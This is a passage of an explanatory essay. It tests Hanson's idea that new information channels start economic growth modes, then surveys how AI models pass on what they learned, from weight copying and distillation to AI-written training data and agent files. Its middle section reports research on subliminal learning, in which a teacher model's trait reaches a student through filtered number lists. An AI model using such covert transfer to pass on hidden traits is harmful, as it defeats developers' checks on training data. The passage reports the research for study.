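| Writing | Yes, if its store counts as separate from speech | 5,000 years ago | Industry | About 5 | Miss |
| Printing | No | 1450 | Industry | 0.3 | Undecided |
| Networks of experts | No | 1650 | Industry | 0.1 | Hit on date only |
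| Electronic computing | On some schemes | 1950 | None since | 5 so far | Miss so far |

Writing is the clearest case of a new channel that did not start a growth mode. It appeared almost exactly halfway between the start of farming and the start of industry, about five doublings of the economy from each. That is roughly 32-fold growth between the invention of writing and the Industrial Revolution, and no plausible error in the population figures could remove a gap of that size. In Hanson's fitted curves, farming overtakes foraging later, around 4800 BC, but writing still came about two doublings too late to have caused it. Writing also does well on the tests for a new system, because it stores information outside the brain and a scribe can copy a text accurately without understanding it.

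Language is a much weaker exception than Hanson's list implies. If people began to speak 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, they did so less than half a doubling time of the foraging economy before farming began, and language fits as well as printing does. But nobody knows when speech began. Bentley and O'Brien (2012) point out in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* that language leaves no fossils, and Benzon notes in *Stagnation and Beyond* that speech may be considerably older than his table shows. If speech is 500,000 years old, it preceded farming by about two doubling times.

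Growth may also have changed after people began to speak. Baker puts the human population at 10,000 or fewer after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, half a million by 30,000 years ago and six million at the dawn of farming. A rise from 10,000 to six million is about nine doublings in 64,000 years, or one every 7,000 years. That is about 35 times as fast as Hanson's foraging mode, and it starts around the time when many scholars think language began. Hanson's steady line from two million years ago to the eve of farming would not show such a change even if it were real.

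These figures don't support strong conclusions. Some of the growth would be recovery from a disaster, and Deevey's old estimate for 25,000 BC is more than six times Baker's for a few thousand years earlier. Hanson is right that language brought no visible jump, but with data this bad, that is little evidence about whether there was one.

The same is true of sex, because Hanson's series of brain sizes begins long after organisms first combined their genes, and there is no earlier series to compare it with.

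Computing differs in having good figures. It has been in use for about five doublings of the industrial economy, and the world economy has not moved to a faster mode. Turney cites estimates that the world's computing capacity per person rose 58 percent a year between 1986 and 2007, doubling every 18 months, and that storage per person rose 23 percent a year. By the same source's figures, the economy grew 6 to 8.5 percent a year. In Hanson's account, a new mode begins as a fast-growing sector of this kind, but Hanson also observes that such sectors are common and that nearly all of them slow down when the size of the rest of the economy limits them.

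### Printing and the growth of cities

Printing came about a third of a doubling before industry, so the dates allow it to be a cause but hardly support the idea. An economy grows by only about 26 percent in a third of a doubling, and most estimates of world population would not show a modest change of pace over so short a period. Economists had found no effect of the press on national output or income when Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked for one in the growth of individual cities.

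Before the press, copying a Bible took one person about a year, according to the Boston University lecture slides *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024). Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press in Mainz between 1446 and 1450. Book prices fell by two-thirds over the next half century, and by 1500 printers were working in 205 cities. Dittmar compared the later growth of these cities with that of cities without a press, controlling for size, location, political status, universities and the security of property.

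Between 1400 and 1500, the cities that adopted printing did not grow statistically significantly faster than the others. Between 1500 and 1600, they grew by an extra 0.19 in natural logarithms, so they ended the century about 21 percent larger than similar cities without a press.

Dittmar used distance from Mainz to address the possibility that printers chose cities that were about to prosper. Casting durable type required a particular alloy of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept secret for decades. Most early printers had trained with Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early. Before printing, distance from Mainz had no clear connection with a city's growth, its size or whether it had a university, but afterwards nearer cities grew faster.

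When Dittmar used only the differences in adoption that distance from Mainz could predict, the estimated effect rose to 0.58 log points, which would make a printing city 78 percent larger after a century. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a tripling. He found no significant effect when he repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, which makes it less likely that distance from Mainz was a proxy for something else. Dittmar acknowledges that the cities near Mainz may have been unusually well placed to benefit.

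This is good evidence that the press mattered, but the effect is far too small to be a change of mode. European cities grew by an average of 0.27 log points over the century. The smaller estimate and the share of cities with presses imply that printing cities grew by about 0.41 and the others by about 0.22, so printing nearly doubled the growth rate. The same calculation with the larger estimate gives a ratio of about six, while the growth rates of Hanson's modes differ by a factor of at least 60.

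The growth advantage also seems to have faded. Cumulative extra growth was 0.19 log points by 1600, 0.26 by 1700 and 0.30 by 1800, so nearly two-thirds of it came in the first century. A channel that raised the level of knowledge once, without changing its growth rate, would produce this pattern. But so would the spread of presses to the comparison cities after 1500, which could have let them catch up.

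City growth is an imperfect guide to economic growth. More people died than were born in early modern cities, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants. Printing cities may have grown partly by drawing people who would otherwise have moved to other towns. Dittmar has evidence against this, but a world total could still have stayed much the same. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on the history blog ACOUP, counts the diseases of the Columbian Exchange among the great downward corrections in population. Those diseases struck the Americas in the same century, so even a substantial gain in Europe would be hard to see in a global series.

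Ports account for most of the effect. Among the 45 port cities in one of Dittmar's samples, the 16 with early presses grew by an extra 1.39 log points between 1500 and 1600, a fourfold difference. Inland, the extra growth was only 0.10 log points, which could easily be chance. Sixteen cities is a small number, but the result has a reasonable explanation. Printers produced hundreds of arithmetic textbooks and manuals that taught merchants to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep accounts. People in ports had the most use for these skills. They also had to live near a press to benefit fully from it, because books were heavy and easily damaged. Transport and insurance for one shipment of 21 books from Lyon to Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

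Dittmar thinks that printing probably did less to spread industrial techniques, because these travelled mainly with skilled workers. For example, craftsmen carried the press itself across Europe for nearly a century before anyone is known to have published instructions for making type. This weakens the case that printing was the channel that started the industrial mode, since the knowledge industry needed still moved largely from person to person.

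China is a further difficulty. The Boston University slides date movable type there to around 1000, some 450 years before Gutenberg, and Baker describes a burst of population growth and innovation in Song China at about the same time, but no industrial mode followed. The Chinese may well not have used movable type on the European scale, but then the explanation lies in whatever made Europeans use it so much, rather than in the channel itself. Competition may have been part of the reason. In *New media, competition and growth*, a study of more than 7,000 European printing firms, Dittmar finds that when an owner-manager died prematurely, new firms entered the city's market and competition increased for a long time afterwards.

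### Histories divided by information

Hanson starts from growth rates and looks for causes. Other scholars have divided history by changes in information without trying to match doubling times, so their schemes offer a partial check on his.

Benzon and Hays distinguish four ranks of culture by how people form abstract ideas. In *The Evolution of Cognition*, Benzon (2023) associates the ranks with speech, writing, arithmetic in Arabic notation, and computing. Each gives people a new way to think as well as a new way to pass on what they know. For example, speakers can build an abstract idea from a metaphor, and people with written numerals can follow an algorithm. Benzon dates the ranks to roughly 50,000, 5,000, 500 and 50 years ago. He doubts that the intervals can keep shrinking tenfold, because people need time to think their way out of the system they grew up in.

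Benzon equates the second rank with agricultural society and the third with industrial society. But he places the second rank between 5,000 and 10,000 years ago, in societies with systematic agriculture, walled cities and written texts, and that range includes both the start of farming and the start of writing, which were five doublings apart. Arabic arithmetic came closer to the start of its mode, preceding industry by about 0.3 doublings. Speech came long after the foraging mode began, and computing has not yet started a mode. Benzon also acknowledges that the theory describes the ranks but does little to explain why one gave way to the next.

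Bentley and O'Brien propose only three turning points: language, the storage of information outside the brain, and machines that process it without human help. They see the second in the cave art and ornaments that became common in Europe 35,000 to 45,000 years ago, long before writing. They regard everything else, including farming and industry, as derived from changes in storage and communication. They call such a change a tipping point, a threshold at which a small disturbance alters a system irreversibly, perhaps well before anyone can see the result. This would explain the long delay after writing, but it would explain a delay of any other length equally well, so no date could count as evidence against it.

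Turney's scheme is useful for the opposite reason, because its cultural transitions have little to do with information. Turney looks for the conditions that allow evolution to keep producing new things indefinitely and arrives at five. Units must reproduce, combine and split, differ in success, cooperate as parts of larger wholes, and pass on their variations. He then checks these against seven biological transitions from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, the evolution of language, and seven cultural transitions that the sociologists Patrick Nolan and Gerhard Lenski defined by how societies make their living:

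- growing plants
- herding animals
- working copper and bronze
- ploughing
- working iron
- burning fossil fuels
- using information technology

All fifteen cases satisfy the conditions, but Turney did not examine any events that were not transitions, so we don't know whether the conditions would exclude them. The conditions are also broad enough that a larger society counts as a combination of units, as does the partnership between people and their crops. Turney claims only that the conditions make a transition possible, not that they make it likely, so they cannot predict when growth will speed up. On this evidence, biological and economic transitions may share only what any long process of evolution requires.

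Growing plants and herding animals belong to Hanson's farming mode, and fossil fuels belong to industry. The remaining four cultural transitions did not start a mode. Writing has no entry of its own. Turney mentions it as one of several innovations, along with money and irrigation, that came out of the large societies of the Bronze Age. If that order is right, writing was a product of a growing economy before it could cause growth.

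Energy may fit the recent modes better than information does. Bentley and O'Brien mention anthropologist Leslie White's older scheme, in which cultures advance by harnessing new sources of energy, from human muscle to domesticated species to coal and gas. Farming and industry each began around the time a new source came into use. English ironworks switched from wood to coal, and Turney reports that their output rose from 68,000 tons in 1788 to 1.6 million in 1845, doubling every 12 or 13 years. This is close to the pace of Hanson's industrial mode, though it covers only one industry in one country. A new fuel by itself would raise output only to a new level. For growth to continue, people had to keep improving the engines and furnaces and telling one another how.

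### Necessary, combined or matched afterwards

Hanson thinks his exceptions were probably important for later growth but not sufficient on their own. This amounts to the weaker reading of the proposal, in which every new mode needs a new channel but some new channels do not start a mode. The record is compatible with this reading, since language probably arose between the start of foraging and the start of farming, and writing and printing arose between the start of farming and the start of industry. No society industrialized without writing, but none did so without iron either. Because channels stay open once they exist, every later mode is bound to have some channel before it. The claim that channels are necessary is therefore easy to satisfy and gives little guidance about what to expect when a new channel appears.

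Channels may also work only in combination, with each other or with something else. There is more direct evidence for this. Printing had a large effect in ports, where merchants could use arithmetic and bookkeeping, and very little effect elsewhere. Population density may matter in the same way. *Growth Mode Jump Example*, another of Hanson's posts, discusses a computer simulation in which groups keep complex skills only if enough people are in contact. Genetic estimates of past populations suggest that Europe reached the required density about 45,000 years ago, when elaborate tools and art became common there, and that parts of Africa had reached it earlier. People who could already imitate and perhaps speak would then have been unable to build up their skills until they had enough neighbours.

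Hanson accepts that people began to improve their techniques more quickly, but notes that even here their numbers did not clearly grow faster until farming. He wonders whether farming needed a still higher density or a certain stock of techniques. He had earlier suggested that a new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology. That would explain why channels sometimes open long before a mode begins, but the channel would then be only one of several conditions, and not necessarily the last to be met.

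Combinations are also easy to find in hindsight, because ten candidate channels and conditions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A researcher could test the idea by naming a combination in advance and then looking for places where one part of it was missing. Dittmar's comparison of ports and inland cities comes close to this for printing, but he was explaining city growth, not the start of a growth mode.

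The remaining explanation is that people have matched channels to modes in hindsight. Suppose an innovation in information was equally likely to come at any point in the 10,000 years of the farming mode. The chance that it would fall within 330 years of the Industrial Revolution, as printing did, is about 3 percent. But printing is one of many candidates, including the alphabet, paper, Arabic numerals, universities, postal services and double-entry bookkeeping. With 20 independent candidates, the chance that at least one would fall that close is about even. Innovations also became more frequent as the population grew, so the true chance is higher.

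Hanson's evidence for networks of experts has a similar weakness. The 15-year doubling time of scientific journals since 1750 matches one of his estimates for the industrial mode, but journals and scientific societies doubled only every 30 years in the century before 1750. The number of important discoveries has doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. Hanson notes that broader measures of science grow faster and narrower ones more slowly, so one can find a measure to match nearly any doubling time in this range. He concludes that the match supports his idea only weakly.

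For farming and industry, the simplest explanation at present is that the growth modes were matched to new channels after the fact. The causes Hanson proposes for these modes are mostly not new inheritance systems, the channels that do pass the tests appeared at other times or at unknown dates, and energy fits the modes at least as well. The case for culture is stronger because people could not have accumulated techniques as they did through genetic inheritance alone. This would remain true even if the dates were revised by half a million years.

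### Growth without distinct modes

All of this assumes that there were distinct growth modes. The rival view, which Roodman's equation expresses, is that growth has sped up continuously through a mechanism that requires no new channels. Open Philanthropy, which published his work on the subject, traces the idea through Kremer's 1993 study to a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the mechanism as a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas.

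Hanson's sum of four exponentials fit the record with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best simple curve of continuous acceleration. The simple curve also reached infinity in 2004. But a model with more parameters will nearly always fit better. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that the series of modes owes much of its appeal to a folk belief in separate agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best and growth clearly kept accelerating. The commenter agrees that farming could have caused a real break, because food production can keep increasing in a way that foraging cannot. For the last 10,000 years, though, the commenter thinks scholars have too many stories about sudden changes, none of them compelling.

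Inheritance channels could still matter if growth accelerated smoothly. Writing, numerals, paper, printing and journals might each have slightly increased the speed at which people learned from one another, and together their effects would look like a continuous curve. That would explain why no single channel lines up well with a mode, but it would also remove the proposal's central claim, that a new channel marks the start of a new mode. Cold Takes allows for some periods of smooth acceleration and others that look more like separate modes. To tell them apart, historians would need population and output figures accurate to within a fraction of a doubling, which they lack for most of the past.

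## How AI systems store and pass on what they have learned

Researchers can copy what an AI model has learned, repeat the copying over many generations and measure what is lost. This gives them figures for the fidelity and capacity of these channels, whereas historians mostly have guesses, because nobody can go back and measure how much of a master's skill a medieval apprentice picked up.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts to improve its predictions. Its architecture is its layout, including the number and width of its layers. In 2026, what one model has learned reaches other models in six main ways.

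| Channel | What passes on | How exactly | Main cost | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | All the weights | Perfectly | Storage and bandwidth | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, then altered | Perfectly, apart from the alterations | Some further training | Some abilities unrelated to the new task |
| Merging | A blend of related models' weights | Partly | Very little computing | Part of what each parent learned |
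| Distillation | A teacher model's outputs | Approximately | Running the teacher and training the student | Whatever the outputs don't show or the student can't hold |
| Training on AI-written text | Samples of earlier models' writing | Approximately, and worst for rare content | A training run | Rare words and facts first |
| Notes, code and skill files | Written records | Perfectly as text | Almost nothing | Whatever nobody wrote down |

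### Copying, fine-tuning and merging weights

Weights are digital, so a computer can copy them without error and check the result. The error threshold, which is the limit that copying errors place on the length of a message, therefore does not restrict the size of a model in practice. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transmit it in under two minutes. The copy has everything the original learned, including its faults. People often deliberately give up some precision by rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantization). At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 35 gigabytes.

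Lack of permission limits the copying of model weights more than copying errors do. Some companies publish their models' weights, while others let people use a model only through a chatbot or a paid API.

Fine-tuning means copying a model and training the copy further on a smaller set of examples. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), reduces the computing resources needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small set of changes to add to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA represents the changes to this grid as the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers. A developer can then share a new version of the model as a file less than a hundredth the size of the original.

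A fine-tuned model can be fine-tuned again, so models form family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs these trees from records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite had 18 direct descendants, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantized, and only two of the 18 had descendants themselves. Some lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

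To study inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, which lists details such as a model's licence, languages and task. Models from the same family had more similar metadata than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent had, on average, metadata more like each other's than like the parent's. Random copying errors would have the opposite result, because each model would differ from its parent only by its own errors, but from its sibling by both sets of errors.

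Siblings can resemble each other more than they resemble their parent if their changes all go the same way. Suppose that 80 percent of a parent's children change some trait, always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent 20 percent of the time, but two siblings match 68 percent of the time, either because both changed (0.8²) or because neither did (0.2²). In this setup, siblings match more often than parent and child whenever more than half of the children change.

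Changes between parent and child models on Hugging Face mostly go in one direction. Among 320,065 parent-child pairs, 15 percent had different licences, and 84 percent of those changes fit a single ordering of licences that runs broadly from restrictive to permissive. The task changed in 23 percent of pairs. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone. The child's model card, a document describing the model, was about half as long as the parent's, and around 30 percent of descendants had cards with a phrase identifying them as generated by software. Siblings may therefore resemble each other partly because their developers used the same tools.

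These figures describe the labels attached to models, however. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights, so 15 percent is not an error rate for copying what a model has learned. The lineages are evidence that developers build on one another's models for many generations, but the metadata do not show how much of what the first model learned remains in the last.

Merging combines two or more models into one. Laufer and colleagues compare it to sexual reproduction and find it considerably rarer than the other kinds of descent. The simplest method averages the parents' weights. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.56 in one parent and lowered it to 0.48 in the other, the merged model's weight is 0.52. Averaging takes very little computation, but the parents need the same architecture and usually a common ancestor, because weights in the same position can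 have different functions in unrelated networks.

Averaging also differs from sexual reproduction in that repeated averaging would use up the variation that selection needs. A child inherits one parent's variant of a gene whole, so both variants can survive in the population, whereas an average preserves neither. Methods that take some changes from one parent and some from the other are closer to sexual reproduction.

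### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The two can have different architectures, which makes distillation the usual way to transfer abilities from a large model to a small one. In the simplest form, the student trains on text generated by the teacher. A richer form trains it on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Pythia, a family of small research models, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so a Pythia teacher would give the student 50,304 numbers to learn from at each position in a text instead of one token.

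The richer form needs far less text. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used it to pass on a preference for a particular animal. A few hundred different texts, each used repeatedly, transferred about 90 percent as much of the preference as 20,000 texts did.

A better teacher model does not always produce a better student model. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student of a given size learns most from a teacher of a certain size and does worse with a larger one, because the student can no longer reproduce what the teacher does. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes a similar loss in commercial systems that recommend content. Small students still gained from distillation, but a smaller share of the teacher's advantage carried over as the gap between the two widened. Lucas and Moll made a similar assumption about people, that the chance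 of learning from someone falls as the difference in productivity grows.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on things that nobody meant to teach. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They threw out every answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning.

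The effect can be strong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student that learned through a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all free to change.

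Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a starting model, and gave a mathematical argument for why. Telling a network to love owls slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those numbers by making much the same internal change, which also gives it the love of owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the connection between owls and numbers is essentially arbitrary, so a network that started out differently would connect them differently. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this by measuring the internal change that corresponds to a trait. Making that change in a model helps it predict the text of a teacher with the trait, most reliably when the teacher is a copy of the same model.

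More recent work shows that the effect is much stronger when teacher and student share a starting model, but can still occur without one. Tang and colleagues varied what teacher and student had in common and compared each student with control students, which had learned from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students that came to favour the animal more than any control did, and the typical increase among those students.

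| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in the probability of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

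The models in these experiments were small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training that also damaged the student's command of language. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, sharing a model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But this route is less hidden than it looks, because in a test with two Pythia models of different sizes, almost all of the transfer from the smaller to the larger disappeared when training ignored the probabilities of animal names.

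The claim that subliminal learning depends on LoRA has not held up. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) made it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* because the effect peaked at middling ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Feng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. They also found transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights, though this took far more data, and Tang and colleagues obtained the same result in Pythia.

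Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile, and the dispute over LoRA does not affect this finding. They fine-tuned a student using a standard opening instruction that identified it as Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. The student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers about its favourite animal when given that instruction, but in only 13 percent without it, barely above the untrained model's 9 percent. The trait can also change during transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes move further towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own.

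A book contains much the same information for anyone who knows the language, but a model's output also contains information that human readers would miss and that closely related models pick up best. Developers who want to control what a model trained on that output inherits can't rely on removing every mention of a trait from the training data.

### Training on text that earlier models wrote

Models also inherit from their predecessors without anyone arranging it, because developers train them largely on web text, some of which earlier models wrote. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages, corrected for errors in AI-detection software, and estimated that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year. It was lowest,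 at 12 percent, on the most heavily linked sites, so developers who favour those sites would train on less AI text.

If each model learns only from text written by the one before, information is lost. A word that occurs on average once in 30,000 tokens will be missing from about 37 percent of samples of that length, and a model that never sees the word can't pass it on. Rare words therefore tend to disappear first. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) called this model collapse. The paper tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. The model scored 34 after training on real Wikipedia text. Successors trained on the previous generation's text scored 20 to 28 points worse, but the damage was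 minor when each generation also saw a random 10 percent of the original text.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous two. The first generation learned from 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later generation learned from the same amount of text, part of it fresh text from the book and the rest generated by its predecessor. The percentages below are relative to the number of rare words in the first generation's text.

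| Fresh text in each generation | Rare words in the fresh part alone | Rare words present after 12 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% |
| 10% | 15% | 49% |
| 30% | 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% |
| All earlier text kept | Not measured | 100% |

Le predicted these losses to within 3 percentage points with a formula from population genetics that treats the words as gene variants and the fresh text as migrants from outside. A simpler formula gives an idea of the fidelity. Let φ be the share of rare words that the fresh text supplies and σ the share of the remaining ones that copying preserves. The share q that a lineage can hold on to is then

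q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ)

With 30 percent fresh text, φ is 0.40 and q is 0.75, so σ must be about 0.78, which means that each generation of copying loses roughly a fifth of the rare words. After 12 generations without fresh text, 20 percent of the rare words remained, more than the 5 percent expected at that rate, because the words that survive the first few generations tend to be the more common ones.

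After ten generations of learning only from its predecessors' writing, OPT-125m had 59 percent of its rare words, whereas sampling losses alone would have left 33 percent. Every generation began from the same weights, which Meta had trained on a lot of other text. Le thinks those weights repeatedly restored lost words.

Model collapse depends on discarding the old text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to all the earlier text, including the original. In a simplified mathematical version, replacing the text adds the same error each generation, so the total grows without limit. Keeping all the text makes the error added by generation i proportional to 1/i²,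 so the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. For a model that drew faces, errors still rose slowly even when they kept all the earlier images.

AI-written text can speed up learning. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web pages and text from another model. When data was plentiful, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached a given level of accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone were no faster than ordinary ones, and artificial textbooks alone were clearly worse. The experiments covered only one generation of copying, so they don't show what would happen after ten. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025),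 larger models, of up to 12 billion weights, could be trained on about twice the share of AI-written text that smaller ones could before suffering the same damage.

Developers usually select the text they train on, and selecting for resemblance to existing text removes content that is already scarce. Le trained each generation of OPT-125m on the half of its predecessor's writing to which the predecessor assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, the model retained 5 percent of its rare words, compared with 57 percent when a random half was kept.

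In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-weight models on their own writing for ten generations and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without selection, the score rose to 0.47 in the third generation and then fell to 0.31. It held up only when they selected passages for usefulness. A separate model tested every passage, for example by checking that a reader could answer questions from it, and they kept the best 70 percent. Keeping a random 70 percent did not have this effect.

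New text has to come from people, who have less reason to find things out themselves when they can ask a model. Le adapts Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of animal and human learning. Suppose finding out a fact takes effort worth 30 percent of the value of the right answer. People will switch to asking the model as long as it is right more than 70 percent of the time. As they switch, they write less that is new and the next model gets worse, until the model is right exactly 70 percent of the time and nobody is better off than before it existed. If people could check an answer with effort worth 5 percent of its value, accuracy would settle at about 93 percent instead. Le has not tested this on real people. The strict paradox also assumes that everyone needs the same effort to find things out, since otherwise those who need the most effort gain.

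### Notes, code and skill files

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Agents can leave written records for other agents. A coding agent may save a working program, a note about what it tried, or a skill file with instructions for a particular kind of task. Copies of these records are exact and cost almost nothing to make. A skill file of 2,000 words is about 96,000 bits, less than a ten-millionth the size of the 70-billion-weight model.

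Information can be lost when an agent fails to record the detail that made its method work, or when the next agent misreads the record. Program code has an advantage over advice because the next agent can run it and see whether it works.

Written records can also outlast the weights of the model that produced them. Clark's essay *Into the mist*, published in the newsletter Import AI in February 2026, describes Moltbook, a social network where tens of thousands of agents wrote posts for one another. Some posts described what it is like for an agent to switch its underlying model from Claude 4.5 Opus to Kimi K2.5, which comes from a different company. An agent that keeps its files through such a switch passes information between two models that could never share weights. Clark expects agents to use sites like Moltbook to influence newcomers that arrive without memories.

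Hallgren (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cognitive Tools in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, develops a theory of how tools might spread among agents. An agent can use a complex tool only if it already has the simpler tools it relies on. Hallgren therefore predicts long periods of little spread, followed by sudden spread once enough agents have the simpler tools. Neither Hallgren nor Clark measured how often an agent that reads another's instructions can do what the other agent did. That figure would be needed to compare this channel with the others.

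### How much a model, a genome and an hour of speech contain

The table compares the sizes of three messages, assuming speech at 150 words a minute, transcribed at 6 characters per word (including the space) and 8 bits per character.

| Message | Calculation | Raw bits |
|---|---|---|
| One model's weights | 70 billion weights × 16 bits | 1.12 trillion |
| One human genome | 3.1 billion letters × 2 bits | 6.2 billion |
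| One hour of speech, written down | 9,000 words × 6 characters × 8 bits | 432,000 |

By this count, the model stores as much data as 180 genomes, or almost 300 years of continuous speech. But these figures measure storage size, which overstates the amount of useful knowledge.

A model's weights hold less information than the storage space they occupy. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and so can only be memorized (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). The models memorized at most about 3.6 bits per weight. If this also holds for much larger models than those tested, the 70-billion-weight model can memorize about 250 billion bits, less than a quarter of its raw size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from several studies. It also cites an estimate that memorizing every fact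 in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model with about a trillion weights, trained on 100 passes through the data.

Even that smaller figure measures how much a model can store, not how useful the stored information is. A model that filled its 250 billion bits with random digits would be worthless. Much of the human genome also seems to matter little, since comparisons between species suggest that selection preserves only about a tenth of it.

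The same content can also vary greatly in size. An hour of speech takes up about 230 million bits as a telephone signal and 432,000 as a plain transcript. Because English is predictable, good compression could shrink the transcript to roughly 54,000 bits. A message's value also depends on the recipient. A warning that a certain plant is poisonous takes a few hundred bits, and it can save the life of someone who knows which plant the speaker means. A second copy of a model adds another 1.12 trillion bits without adding any knowledge.

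### Where the channels are weak

Exact copying works only between networks with the same architecture, because a weight has no meaning apart from its place in a particular network. Pythia's versions with 160 million and 410 million weights come from the same project, but their layers differ in number and width, so neither can use the other's weights directly. For this reason, models of different sizes often count as separate families on Hugging Face, and Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as unrelated. To transfer knowledge between architectures, developers usually have to use distillation or text, which are slower and lose more of it.

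Developers also often train a new model from random starting weights instead of continuing from an old one. The new model then inherits the code, the training methods and the data, including any text its predecessors wrote that ended up there. It has to learn everything else again, and the amount of training data has been growing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion.

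When the world changes, restarting from the original weights can pass on less outdated information than inheriting the previous generation's weights, though at lower accuracy. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m for ten generations on text about where they lived, 30 percent of it fresh. Some lineages inherited the previous generation's weights, while others restarted from Meta's original weights every time. When nobody moved, the inheriting models gave the right city for 65 percent of people and the restarting models for 19 percent. When each person had a 40 percent chance of moving between generations, the inheriting models gave the right city for 28 percent and a former city for 21 percent, compared with 12 percent and 8 percent for the restarting models. The inheriting models also did worse in a separate test on summaries of research papers,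 where they gradually lost rare words that Meta's original weights would have restored.

Most of what a deployed model learns in use never reaches its weights. If a user corrects a chatbot, the correction becomes part of the text the model works from in that conversation, but the weights don't change, so the model may well make the same mistake with the next user. The correction survives only if someone saves it in a file that later agents read, or the developer collects the conversation and trains a later model on it. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of real people using these systems to become more valuable as AI-written text fills the web.

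## Whether AI is a new inheritance system

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought computers might bring a further transition. In *The Origins of Life* (1999), which presents their theory to general readers, they expected electronic storage and transmission to have effects as profound as those of the genetic code or language. They also asked whether electronic devices might one day reproduce themselves and replace the living things that made them, and said they did not know.

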